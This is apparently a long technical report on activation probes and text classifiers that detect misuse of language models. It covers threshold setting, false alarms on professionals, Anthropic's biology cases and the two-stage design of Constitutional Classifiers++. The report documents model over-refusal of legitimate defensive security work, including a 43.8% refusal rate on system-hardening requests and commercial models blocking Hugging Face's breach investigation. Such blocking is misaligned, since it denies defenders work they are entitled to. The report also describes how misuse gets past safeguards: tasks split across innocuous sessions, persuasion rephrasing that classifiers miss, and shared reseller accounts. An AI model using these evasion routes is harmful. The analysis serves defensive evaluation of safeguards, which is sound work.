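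Despite their high AUROC, the probes caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts on average at a threshold that held false alarms to 1%. That 1% was measured across both everyday and alarming-sounding harmless instructions, so the rate on the alarming-sounding ones alone could be higher. A text classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught just 30% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

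The study partly supports Zhao and colleagues. Detection was just as good in versions of the models from which developers had removed the refusal mechanism (AUROC differed by at most 0.003), so these probes can't have depended on refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026) also found that recognising harm didn't always lead to refusal. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the activations at layer 20 were on the dangerous side of a probe's boundary, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

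Different probes appear to find different harmfulness directions, even in the same layer. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the highest activation values over the request's tokens and another from only the values after the closing markers. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, though each still detected harm well under the other's method. An operator therefore has to test the probe it runs, and should repeat the test when the model changes. Tsatsos could reuse his probes with little loss, but in Llorente-Saguer's tests on Gemma 3, a direction from the base model caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at 1% false alarms, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

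The layer at which a probe succeeds can't by itself show whether it reads intent or only subject matter. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a harmfulness score stayed near zero through roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily for harmful prompts, in four model families. That would fit a model that gradually computes harmfulness from context. But *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 from both early and late layers. Success at early layers makes it more likely that a probe relies on vocabulary, though a late-layer probe can rely on vocabulary too.

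*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information in Llama 3.1 is linearly separable, meaning that a simple boundary can divide safe from unsafe. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one layer of that model needs 4,097, so their good performance is weak evidence that a simple boundary would be enough. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harm caught, was 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others, so the choice of test set also mattered a good deal here.

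### Changing the role, then the request

No published test of a misuse probe appears to vary who is asking, and why, while keeping the question fixed. An operator can run such a test on the three requests from the nurse, the analyst and the student, first by keeping each question word for word and changing the stated role and setting, then by keeping the role and changing what the person asks for.

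| Version | Nurse | Security analyst | Chemistry student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to keep | At what dose does this drug become toxic? | Why is this published flaw exploitable? | How does a nerve agent affect the body? |
| Expected role, harmless setting | Her patient may have taken too much | Her bank runs the affected software | He is revising for a toxicology exam |
| Unrelated role, harmless setting | A bookkeeper whose flatmate may have taken too much | A florist whose web shop runs the software | A musician who has just seen a documentary |
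| Expected role, harmful setting | She wants a patient dead | She wants revenge on a former employer | He wants to hurt his classmates |
| Expected role, harmless request | How should the ward store the drug? | Which update fixes the flaw? | How does the antidote work? |
| Expected role, forbidden request | How can I make an overdose look natural? | Write code to break into this company | How could I make the agent at home? |

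It is best to compare the probe's raw sums. The final scores run together near 0 and 1, so a large change in the sum can look like a small change in the score. The operator then calculates three differences for each question:

- role effect = sum with the unrelated role − sum with the expected role
- purpose effect = sum in the harmful setting − sum in the harmless setting
- request effect = sum for the forbidden request − sum for the harmless request

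Everything else should stay as similar as possible within each pair. The table below shows how four idealised probes would respond to the nurse's messages. The sums are invented, and a positive sum raises an alarm.

| Message | Probe responds to subject | To claimed role | To purpose | To what is asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, toxic dose, patient in danger | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Bookkeeper, toxic dose, flatmate in danger | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
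| Nurse, toxic dose, wants a patient dead | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Nurse, storing the drug | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Nurse, disguising an overdose | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

A subject probe flags everything about the drug, including questions about its storage, so all three effects are close to zero while the sums stay high. A probe that responds to the claimed role clears anyone who claims to be a nurse, even one who announces a plan to murder someone. This is the worst result for security, but an operator who only counted false alarms on nurses' questions would mistake it for success. A purpose probe responds to the stated wish to kill and does not respond to the change from nurse to bookkeeper.

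The last column is the easiest to confuse with a purpose probe, since both flag the disguised overdose. They differ on the third message, which pairs a harmless question with a stated intent to kill. The XSTest results suggest that a well-trained probe is more likely to resemble the last column than the purpose column, because the public test sets mostly measure how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Real probes will show a mix of all four patterns.

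These differences shouldn't be trusted without several controls. Any added sentence can change the result, particularly under a rule that averages over tokens, so the versions should be about equally long, and one extra version should add something irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather. Harmful purposes also tend to be described in harmful words, so some of the murderous settings should use mild language ("he won't be troubling the ward much longer"), and some innocent ones should contain alarming words, such as a mention of a patient who tried to kill himself. The operator can also train a word-count classifier on the probe's training data and run it on the same messages. If it produces the same differences, vocabulary is enough to explain them.

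Three questions are far too few for a conclusion. With the same tolerances as in the earlier calculations, a paired comparison needs about 7.85 × (*σ*/*δ*)² questions, where *δ* is the average difference worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. Detecting an average difference half as large as the standard deviation takes about 32 questions, each from a different situation. Each profession needs its own set of questions, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk. The varied-purpose prompts of *OpenSafeIntent* could supply some of the material.

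A real difference can also be too small to change whether a message is blocked. If a stated clinical setting lowers the nurse's sum from 3 to 2 and the alarm starts at 0, she gets blocked either way. The operator should report how many messages cross the threshold along with the average differences.

### When two people type the same words

Even a perfect probe can detect a user's purpose only if the text contains evidence of it. Suppose the nurse types only her question, and a poisoner types the same one, each at the start of a new conversation. A model with the same weights and the same preceding text computes the same activations for both, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The probe is a fixed calculation on those activations, so it returns the same score for both users, and no amount of training can make it distinguish them.

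The same limit applies to a text classifier or a human reviewer who sees only the words. They can at best estimate what share of the people who send this text mean harm. If that share is 1 in 1,000, blocking the text stops 999 legitimate users for each harmful one, while allowing it helps the harmful one too. Blocking at random doesn't improve the ratio either, since it stops the same fraction of both groups.

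The operator can still judge how dangerous the answer is. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which examines requests for help in evading unjust rules, bases this judgment on whether someone could take the dangerous knowledge out of the answer and cause harm with it in a completely different context. By that standard, detailed instructions for exploiting a software flaw are dual-use, however good the analyst's reasons. The test helps an operator write a policy that doesn't depend on guessing motives, but it doesn't settle whether to refuse the analyst, who needs those instructions as much as an attacker does.

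### What a conversation can add

One reply to the identical-text argument is that people rarely send a single bare question. They describe a situation, ask follow-ups and react to answers, so two conversations that begin alike soon differ. How much this helps can be calculated:

odds of harm afterwards = odds before × (share of harmful senders who would add this text ÷ share of legitimate senders who would)

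Suppose the person who asked about toxic doses then asks which overdoses are hard to detect after death, and that harmful senders are 50 times as likely as legitimate ones to ask this. The odds that the sender is harmful rise from 1 to 999 to 50 to 999, so about 1 in 21 people who ask both questions means harm. Even with evidence this strong, blocking everyone who asks both would stop about 20 toxicologists, students and crime writers for each person who means harm. The odds would be even only if harmful senders were about 1,000 times as likely as legitimate ones to ask the second question.

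A careful attacker also avoids making openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on malicious uses of Claude, describes an Iranian actor who split malware and phishing work into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over smaller sessions. These results cover the model's refusals and the system as a whole, with no separate figure for a probe. A probe that scores each session separately never processes the whole plan. An operator could combine sessions from one account, but attackers use several accounts, and several people may share one.

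Once the operator has the whole conversation, the model's answer adds no evidence about the user, because it depends only on that conversation, the model's weights and some random choices. New evidence about the user comes only with their next message. The answer does show what the model is about to disclose. An answer to the chemistry student might explain which enzyme a nerve agent blocks, or it might drift into how to make one. A check on the answer can allow the explanation and block the recipe, which spares the student a false alarm, but an attacker who asks for the same explanation also avoids an alarm.

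The obvious way for a legitimate user to add context is to state a profession, but anyone can invent one. Suppose 1,000 people send the toxic-dose question and one of them means harm. If 30% of legitimate senders say they are nurses, and harmful senders do so only 3% of the time, about 1 in 10,000 people who make the claim means harm. A probe trained on this traffic would be right to lower its score for them. If harmful senders learn that the claim works and all start making it, about 1 claimant in 300 means harm, which is three times the average for everyone who asks. A probe that hasn't been retrained will still give claimants the lower score.

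Some evidence suggests that the wording around a request can shift a harmfulness score in this way. Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests that had been rephrased with persuasion techniques and had already succeeded in getting an answer. Latent Guard missed 58%, 35% and 25% of them on the three models, and in some cases the activations lay on the harmless side. Llama Guard 3 missed 82% to 100%. The study didn't vary professions specifically. A claim can also work against honest users, as with the security users who got more refusals after stating that they had authorisation.

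A user can also be truthful about their profession and still have a harmful purpose. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, an intruder claimed that two of the companies he had broken into and extorted had paid him legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws. If they had, he could truthfully have called himself a security researcher. Identity checks at least make it harder to lie about a profession, because they use evidence from outside the conversation.

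### Anthropic's biology cases

The same September report describes five cases in which the users really were working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic says identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also attributes the decision to uncertainty about their aims.

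In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The company doesn't say whether this classifier is a probe, a text classifier or a combination. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment. The researchers wanted to identify mutations that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and to test altered viruses in animals. Such work can help develop vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

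Anthropic became more suspicious because of the institution. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. An investigation then found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. This doesn't prove a plan to build a weapon, but the extra evidence came largely from affiliations and account records, which a probe can use only if the operator includes them in the text.

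Under the definition used here, whether the alarm was false depends on Anthropic's policy. The company says its classifiers are meant to block the construction of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. If the proposal fell under that rule, the alarm was correct, even if every scientist involved wanted a vaccine.

The project continued after the block. The platform's operator regained access within days of the bans, and Claude later helped edit research outputs from the chikungunya work. Those documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic doesn't claim that this wording got them past the classifier, but the case illustrates why a probe's operator should test it on different descriptions of the same experiment.

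The other four cases show how much depended on the subject and on the model in use:

| Research | What happened | Evidence about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers blocked this work on stronger ones | Credible institution; results could help spot a natural pandemic strain or create one |
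| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a whole grant application in about an hour; no block | Explicit aim of weakening the virus; the knowledge could also help preserve or enhance its defences |
| An atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Largely no block | Explicit aim of finding painkillers and other drugs; some molecules had paralytic targets |
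| Computer redesign of toxins | Largely no block | Mostly therapeutic framing; the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

The orthopoxvirus application also gives reason to doubt that account history will reveal intent. It came through a reseller's account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so the account's history did not describe any one person. Explicit requests for a weapon would be easier to deal with, but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says users rarely make them (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

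Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed on the venom and toxin projects. It was meant to keep novices from information about known weapons capable of catastrophe, whereas these projects were expert research on new compounds. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so it can't allow all the benefit while preventing all the harm. Five selected cases can't establish this in general, but the identical-text argument leads to the same conclusion wherever legitimate and harmful projects need the same help.

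Scientists sometimes don't know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest statement of purpose from them would have been wrong.

The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Blocking everything from such institutions would therefore have stopped mostly ordinary work. The search counted research efforts, not alarms on allowed requests, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Nobody has established what the scientists in the five cases intended, so an operator could label their requests only by what its policy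 allows and couldn't use them to measure how well a probe detects intent.

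## Setting the alarm threshold

A legitimate user and an attacker can send the same words, so an operator has to trade false alarms against missed attacks. It does this mainly by setting the threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer nurses and analysts but misses more attacks. Operators usually apply one threshold to everyone, although different kinds of request tend to score in different ranges. An operator can therefore set an exact false alarm rate for everyday conversations without knowing how many professionals it stops.

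A small increase in the false-alarm rate can also greatly increase the share of misuse a detector catches. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. One detector compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. An operator who limited false alarms to 5% would have missed nearly the whole family. Raising the rate above 7.6% would have added false alarms without catching any more of that family.

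### Putting a price on each error

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probe by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates on their validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2.

Their reason is that misuse is very rare. (The paper uses "true negatives" here, evidently by mistake for "true positives".) They want to flag almost no ordinary requests, but they accept an occasional alarm on a hard negative.

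An example with assumed traffic shows why ordinary requests are such a concern. Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are professional dual-use requests and 100 are misuse. The example uses the selected probe's rates on short prompts.

| Kind of request | Requests | Share that raises an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 989,900 | 0.7% | 6,929 |
| Professional dual-use | 10,000 | 6.71% | 671 |
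| Misuse | 100 | 91.42% (8.58% missed) | 91 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.77% | 7,691 |

Of the 7,691 alarms, 91 are correct, a precision of about 1.2%, so the probe raises more than 80 false alarms for every correct one. Nine in ten alarms come from ordinary traffic, even though a professional request is almost ten times as likely to raise one. The figure of 671 false alarms on professional requests is probably too high, because it is calculated as if all 10,000 were hard negatives. At the 1.3% false-alarm rate worked out earlier for a mix with one hard negative in ten, professional requests would raise about 130.

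The weights apply to error rates, so how much a single mistake counts also depends on the number of requests of that kind. In this traffic, one miss counts for 5/100, one false alarm on a professional for 2/10,000, and one on an ordinary user for 50/989,900. A miss therefore counts as much as 990 false alarms on ordinary users, and a false alarm on a professional counts as much as four, even though its weight is 25 times smaller. If professionals sent 100,000 of the million requests, a false alarm on one of them would count only about a third as much as one on an ordinary user. An operator that copied the weights without checking its own traffic would not know how much each kind of mistake counted.

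### The security team's objection

Security teams can reply that their false alarms cluster at bad moments, because someone investigating a breach sends one suspicious-looking request after another. If each request has a 6.71% chance of a false alarm, an analyst who sends ten independent requests has a 50% chance of being interrupted at least once. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that for related requests, this chance can range from the rate for a single request to ten times that rate, here 67%.

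The tasks most affected may also be the most useful. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined requests from a student defence competition and found that models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware, and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities. These figures count refusals by the models themselves, not probe alarms. The paper argues that the burden falls mainly on defenders, since attackers can use models without safeguards.

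Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem during an attack in July 2026. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI attacker. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, safeguards on commercial models restricted this work, and the company finished it with an open-weight model on its own machines. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Kumari writes in *Decoded* that the commercial models repeatedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the security team from an attacker.

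The blocks could have come from the models' own refusals, from probes or from text classifiers, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate for any of them from this incident. But it does weaken the assumption that an alarm on a hard negative is a minor nuisance. The blocks delayed the team in the middle of a breach, and the team stopped using the guarded models for the job. An operator could still decide that missed attacks are worse, but it would need to know how many defenders it is stopping and take them into account when it sets the threshold.

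### Hard negatives missing from the validation data

Because the Gemini study's validation data contained no hard negatives, the weight of 2 could not affect the threshold. Only short ordinary prompts and short attacks counted. (An appendix gives validation counts for other sets, including 80 multi-turn conversations, but the paper's list of data splits marks those sets as unused at this stage.) The quantity to minimise was therefore, apart from a constant divisor,

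50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on short attacks.

A lower threshold was better if it cut the miss rate by more than ten percentage points for each point it added to the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. False alarms on hard negatives did not affect this choice and counted only in the test score that the team later used to compare finished probes. The ordinary prompts in the validation data also covered a narrow range, since none involved coding.

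The team had originally given misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, and published both sets of results. For the selected design they were:

| Test set | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rate** | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 1.64% |
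| **Miss rate** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |

With the lower weight on misses, false alarms on short hard negatives fell by 70% and misses of short attacks almost doubled. In the million-request example, the probe would stop 201 professional requests instead of 671 and 2,079 ordinary ones instead of 6,929. Precision would rise to 3.5%, but the probe would let through about 17 attacks instead of 9, or one more for about every 650 legitimate requests it no longer stopped.

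The hard-negative rates are uncertain because they are based on few alarms, probably a drop from 10 to 3 among 149 short prompts and from 7 to 1 among 61 conversations. The team also used the weights to choose which of 100 training runs to keep, so the two columns may describe different probes rather than one probe at two thresholds.

The weight given to misses also affects how the probe compares with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned a verdict on the text and had no threshold to adjust. At a weight of 5, the probe flagged as many short hard negatives as Pro did. At a weight of 1, it flagged less than a third as many as Pro and had nearly the same error rates on ordinary prompts and short attacks, but it missed almost twice as many multi-turn attacks.

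The published test rates allow a rough check of whether hard negatives in the validation data would have changed the threshold. The table below shows the scores for both versions of the probe, using weights of 50, 5 and 2 and adding one kind of data at a time. The version with the lower total would be chosen.

| Data included | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
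| Short ordinary prompts and short attacks | **77.9** | 94.1 |
| The same, plus short hard negatives | **91.3** | 98.1 |
| The same, plus multi-turn hard negatives | 114.3 | **101.4** |
| The same, plus multi-turn attacks | **245.5** | 298.3 |

Adding short hard negatives to the data narrows the gap between the two candidates, and adding multi-turn ones reverses the choice. Adding multi-turn attacks reverses it again, because the version with fewer false alarms misses so many of them. This comparison uses test data and only two candidates, so it doesn't reconstruct what the team would have done, but it illustrates that changing the data can change the threshold even when the weights stay fixed. An operator that wants false alarms on analysts' requests to count has to include those requests in the data, along with the attacks that most resemble them.

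### Calibrating on general chat logs

Many operators will prefer the simpler method of picking the threshold that flags a fixed share of a set of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues used it to set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This method keeps false alarms low for everyday users but doesn't determine the false alarm rate for groups whose requests score higher than everyday ones.

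Suppose a probe's scores for everyday requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of these requests. If the scores for clinicians' allowed requests have the same spread but a mean of 0.5, the probe flags 0.5% of them. With a mean of 1 it flags 1.8%, and with a mean of 2 it flags 14%. The scores for everyday requests are the same in all three cases, so the operator can't tell which case applies without scoring clinicians' requests.

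Tehabsim and colleagues measured how badly a threshold set on one collection of prompts can work on another, even when both are general. They trained linear probes on four open models to detect jailbreaks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and WildChat. They set a second threshold using ToxicChat.

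| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probes flagged real users two to five times as often as intended. The researchers had set the threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts, but they calculate that chance error from such a small sample would explain a rate of only up to about 9%. Part of the cause is that some of the harmless training examples also came from Dolly, so the probes gave Dolly prompts low scores and the resulting threshold was too low for other prompts. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false alarms there back to about 5% or less, but the probes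 then caught far fewer attacks, because much of their earlier success had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, so real chat logs are a better basis for setting them than curated instructions. But a threshold set on chat logs still may not produce the same alarm rate on an operator's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two earlier safeguards, built from text classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In their first week on real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than the target, but they are averages over all users, and the paper gives no separate rates for professionals.

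### What an average can hide

A published flag rate does set an upper limit on how often a group meets alarms. If the group sends a share *s* of all requests, and the safeguard flags a share *g* of the group's requests and *o* of everyone else's, the overall flag rate is

*r* = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *o*.

The group's rate is highest when all the alarms come from that group, so *g* can be at most *r*/*s*. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their complete system of probe and text classifier. At that overall rate, a group that sends 1% of the traffic could have a flag rate of up to 5%, and a group that sends 0.1% could have a rate of up to 50%.

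These figures are upper limits on a group's flag rate, not estimates of it. In the million-request example, the overall flag rate is 0.77% and professionals send 1% of the requests, so at most 77% of their requests could be flagged, far above the 6.71% assumed. The formula can't show that a safeguard treats chemists or nurses badly, only that a low overall rate is weak evidence that it treats them well, and weakest for the smallest professions.

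An improvement in the average can be equally misleading. Suppose the operator retrains the probe and cuts the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic from 0.7% to 0.1%, with no change for professionals or attackers. The overall flag rate falls from 0.77% to 0.18%, and precision rises from 1.2% to 5.2%. Professionals still get 671 false alarms, and their share of all alarms rises from 9% to 38%.

To protect every group, an operator needs to limit the false-alarm rate in each one. Gao makes this point about monitors that read the activations of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). A limit on the average rate doesn't cap the rate in the worst-affected group. If all groups share one threshold, it must be high enough for the group whose allowed requests score highest, which makes attacks from every group easier to miss. The operator can instead accept a higher limit for some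 groups, but it should choose those limits before seeing the results.

Such a limit also requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* allowed requests from a group. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the *m* requests scored in the group's top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95*ᵐ*. That falls below 5% at *m* = 59, so Gao says at least 59 independent cases are needed to be 95% sure of a 5% limit. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299 cases and a 0.1% limit about 3,000. The 61 multi-turn hard negatives that Kramár and colleagues probably had would barely be enough for a 5% limit, and the operator would need more cases for testing. With the minimum number of cases, the threshold may also be so high that the probe misses most attacks.

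Gao's tests include failures of both kinds. One monitor predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a document or web page. Thresholds meant to limit its false alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. In another test, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few for the procedure to set a threshold. Neither test concerned misuse by users, but an operator could easily have as few harmless cases from a small profession.

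### Figures to publish

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that developers publish their calibration data, the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic, and the share of each attack type caught at a stated false-alarm rate, particularly 1%. Professionals also need figures for their own group. The table below is an example of such a report, using the Gemini study's results and the million-request example.

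| Figure | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Data and rule that set the threshold | Short ordinary prompts and short attacks, weighted 50 to 5 |
| Flag rate for all traffic, per request or per conversation | 0.77% of requests (example) |
| Each professional group's share of traffic | 1% (example) |
| False-alarm rate for each group, with the count and interval | 6.71% of short hard negatives; probably 10 of 149, so 4–12% |
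| Miss rate at the same threshold, by type of attack | 8.58% of short attacks, 26.25% of multi-turn attacks |
| Precision, from a reviewed sample of alarms | 1.2% (example) |

Hard negatives and a random sample of the group's requests should have separate rows. Detailed miss rates could help attackers choose a method, so an operator may have good reason to share them only with outside evaluators. False-alarm rates by profession carry much less of that risk, and a hospital or security firm needs them to judge how often a model will block its staff's legitimate requests.

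## Adding a second check before blocking

Raising a probe's threshold blocks fewer professionals but lets more misuse through. A second check eases this tradeoff. The operator keeps the probe's threshold low, so that it marks nearly all misuse, and sends the marked requests to a slower, more careful classifier instead of blocking them. McKenzie and colleagues, who proposed such an arrangement for high-stakes conversations, point out that a false alarm from the probe then uses computing time but doesn't affect the user. However, professionals benefit only if the second classifier clears the kinds of legitimate request that the probe wrongly marks.

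### How the two stages combine

The probe scores every request and, in some systems, the model's answer as the model writes it. If the score stays below a threshold, the exchange goes ahead. Otherwise, a text classifier gives the conversation its own score or verdict, and a rule combines the two results into a decision on whether to block.

The simplest rule blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it. Anthropic's system takes a weighted average of their sums. Google DeepMind's design gives the probe two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and the text classifier decides the rest.

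The table below applies these rules to invented sums, where a positive sum means suspicion. Under the first two rules, the probe passes a request to the text classifier if its sum is above 0. Under the third, it passes the request if the sum is between −1 and 4. The weighted average uses Anthropic's weights and an illustrative final threshold of 0.

| Request | Probe | Text classifier | Both must alarm | Weighted average | Two thresholds |
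|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, toxic dose | 1 | −3 | Cleared | Cleared (−0.80) | Cleared |
| Pharmacist, long question full of drug names | 3 | −2 | Cleared | Flagged (0.75) | Cleared |
| Analyst, exploitable flaw | 5 | −7 | Cleared | Cleared (−0.40) | Flagged without a second check |
| Student, nerve agent | −0.5 | 1 | Cleared by the probe | Cleared by the probe | Flagged |
| Disguised misuse | 2 | −1 | Missed | Flagged (0.65) | Missed |

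Requiring both the probe and the text classifier to raise an alarm avoids blocking any of the four legitimate users here, but it misses the disguised request. The weighted average catches that request but also flags the pharmacist. With two thresholds, the analyst's request scores too high on the probe to get a second check. The student does get one, and the text classifier raises a false alarm, although the probe alone would have cleared the student at a threshold of 0. A second check can therefore add false alarms as well as remove them, depending on the rule.

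The second check can't catch misuse that the probe clears without escalating, so the first-stage threshold has to be low. In an earlier system, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold to escalate the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

That earlier system screened all traffic with a text classifier instead of a probe. This classifier was about a third the size of the second-stage classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. Because it ran on everything, it accounted for 77% of the system's compute. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute.

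The probe is linear, but it uses the activations from every layer, joined into one long list. Versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks. Training also differs from the basic method in two ways that affect false alarms.

The first is smoothing, the averaging over 16 tokens described earlier. Suppose one token has a sum of 10 and the 15 tokens around it each have a sum of −2. The average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, so the one high token doesn't raise an alarm by itself. Attacks succeeded least often with a window of about 16 tokens. Smoothing helps the pharmacist less, because drug names may keep the sums high for far more than 16 tokens.

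The second change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, although a harmful exchange often begins innocently. An ordinary loss would push the probe to raise its score for the innocent opening too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by how suspicious the probe finds it:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σ e^(*z*)

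*z*ₜ is the smoothed sum at token *t*, σ is the sigmoid function, and *y* is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1, and tokens with high sums get nearly all the weight.

Suppose an exchange has smoothed sums of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions. The last position gets 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, that position is a false alarm and the loss is 2.10, compared with 0.74 if all positions counted equally. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 under equal weighting, so training barely penalises the probe for its low scores at the first two positions. The large penalty for a single false alarm suits a system in which one alarm stops the rest of the answer.

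The loss is low on harmful text even if only one stretch looks suspicious, which is the weakness that He and colleagues criticised. The penalty on harmless text also can't prevent false alarms on chemists' questions if the training data contains no similar ones.

In the paper's comparison, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. Every version refused 0.1% of WildChat's everyday conversations, so the test compared how many attacks each version missed at the same refusal rate. It didn't measure whether either change reduced false alarms on scientists' legitimate requests.

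### Scientists' requests and the weight on the probe

The paper's only finding about scientists is that the probe flagged more of their benign requests than the text classifiers did. The appendices don't give a number for this either. They report refusals only for production traffic as a whole, so the difference could be small or large.

The finding is still a good reason for a second check, because it suggests that the text classifier would clear some of the scientists' requests that the probe flags. The final system uses a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and combines the two sums as follows:

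final sum = 0.55 × probe sum + 0.45 × classifier sum

The paper doesn't give the final threshold, but if it were 0, the classifier's sum would have to be below −1.22 times the probe's to clear a request. If the probe's sum were 3, a score of 0.95, the classifier's would have to be below −3.67, a score of about 0.025, so mild disagreement would not be enough. The weights also don't mean that the probe has 55% of the influence, because one of the two may produce sums that vary more widely than the other's.

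The researchers don't explain why they chose 0.55. In their earlier tests, they chose weights to minimize successful attacks while keeping refusals on WildChat at 0.1%, and found that equal weights were close to the best. That comparison didn't include benign science requests. An operator that wants to protect scientists from false alarms could include their requests when choosing the weights, and might then give the probe less than half the weight.

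Cunningham and colleagues have good evidence that the probe and the small text classifier complement each other in catching attacks. Their rankings of attempted attacks agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that each picks up things the other doesn't. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that, for high-stakes conversations, adding a fine-tuned text classifier improved results even when it was weaker than the probe.

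These results concern harmful or high-stakes text, so they don't establish that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes on chemists' allowed questions. The two may well share some mistakes, because the researchers trained their probe on scores from another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier wrongly scored a type of chemistry question as harmful, the probe would learn the same mistake.

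### A month on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested the combined system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran as a shadow deployment, meaning it checked real requests but did not act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalations.

If the probe had blocked every request it escalated, it would have stopped about one in 18. The text classifier is not the only reason the actual share was lower. The final score also includes the probe's own sum, so a request that barely crossed the escalation threshold could fall below the final threshold even if the classifier rated it mildly suspicious.

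The average of one in 110 may not apply to professionals. For any group,

flag rate = share of requests escalated × share of escalations that end in a flag.

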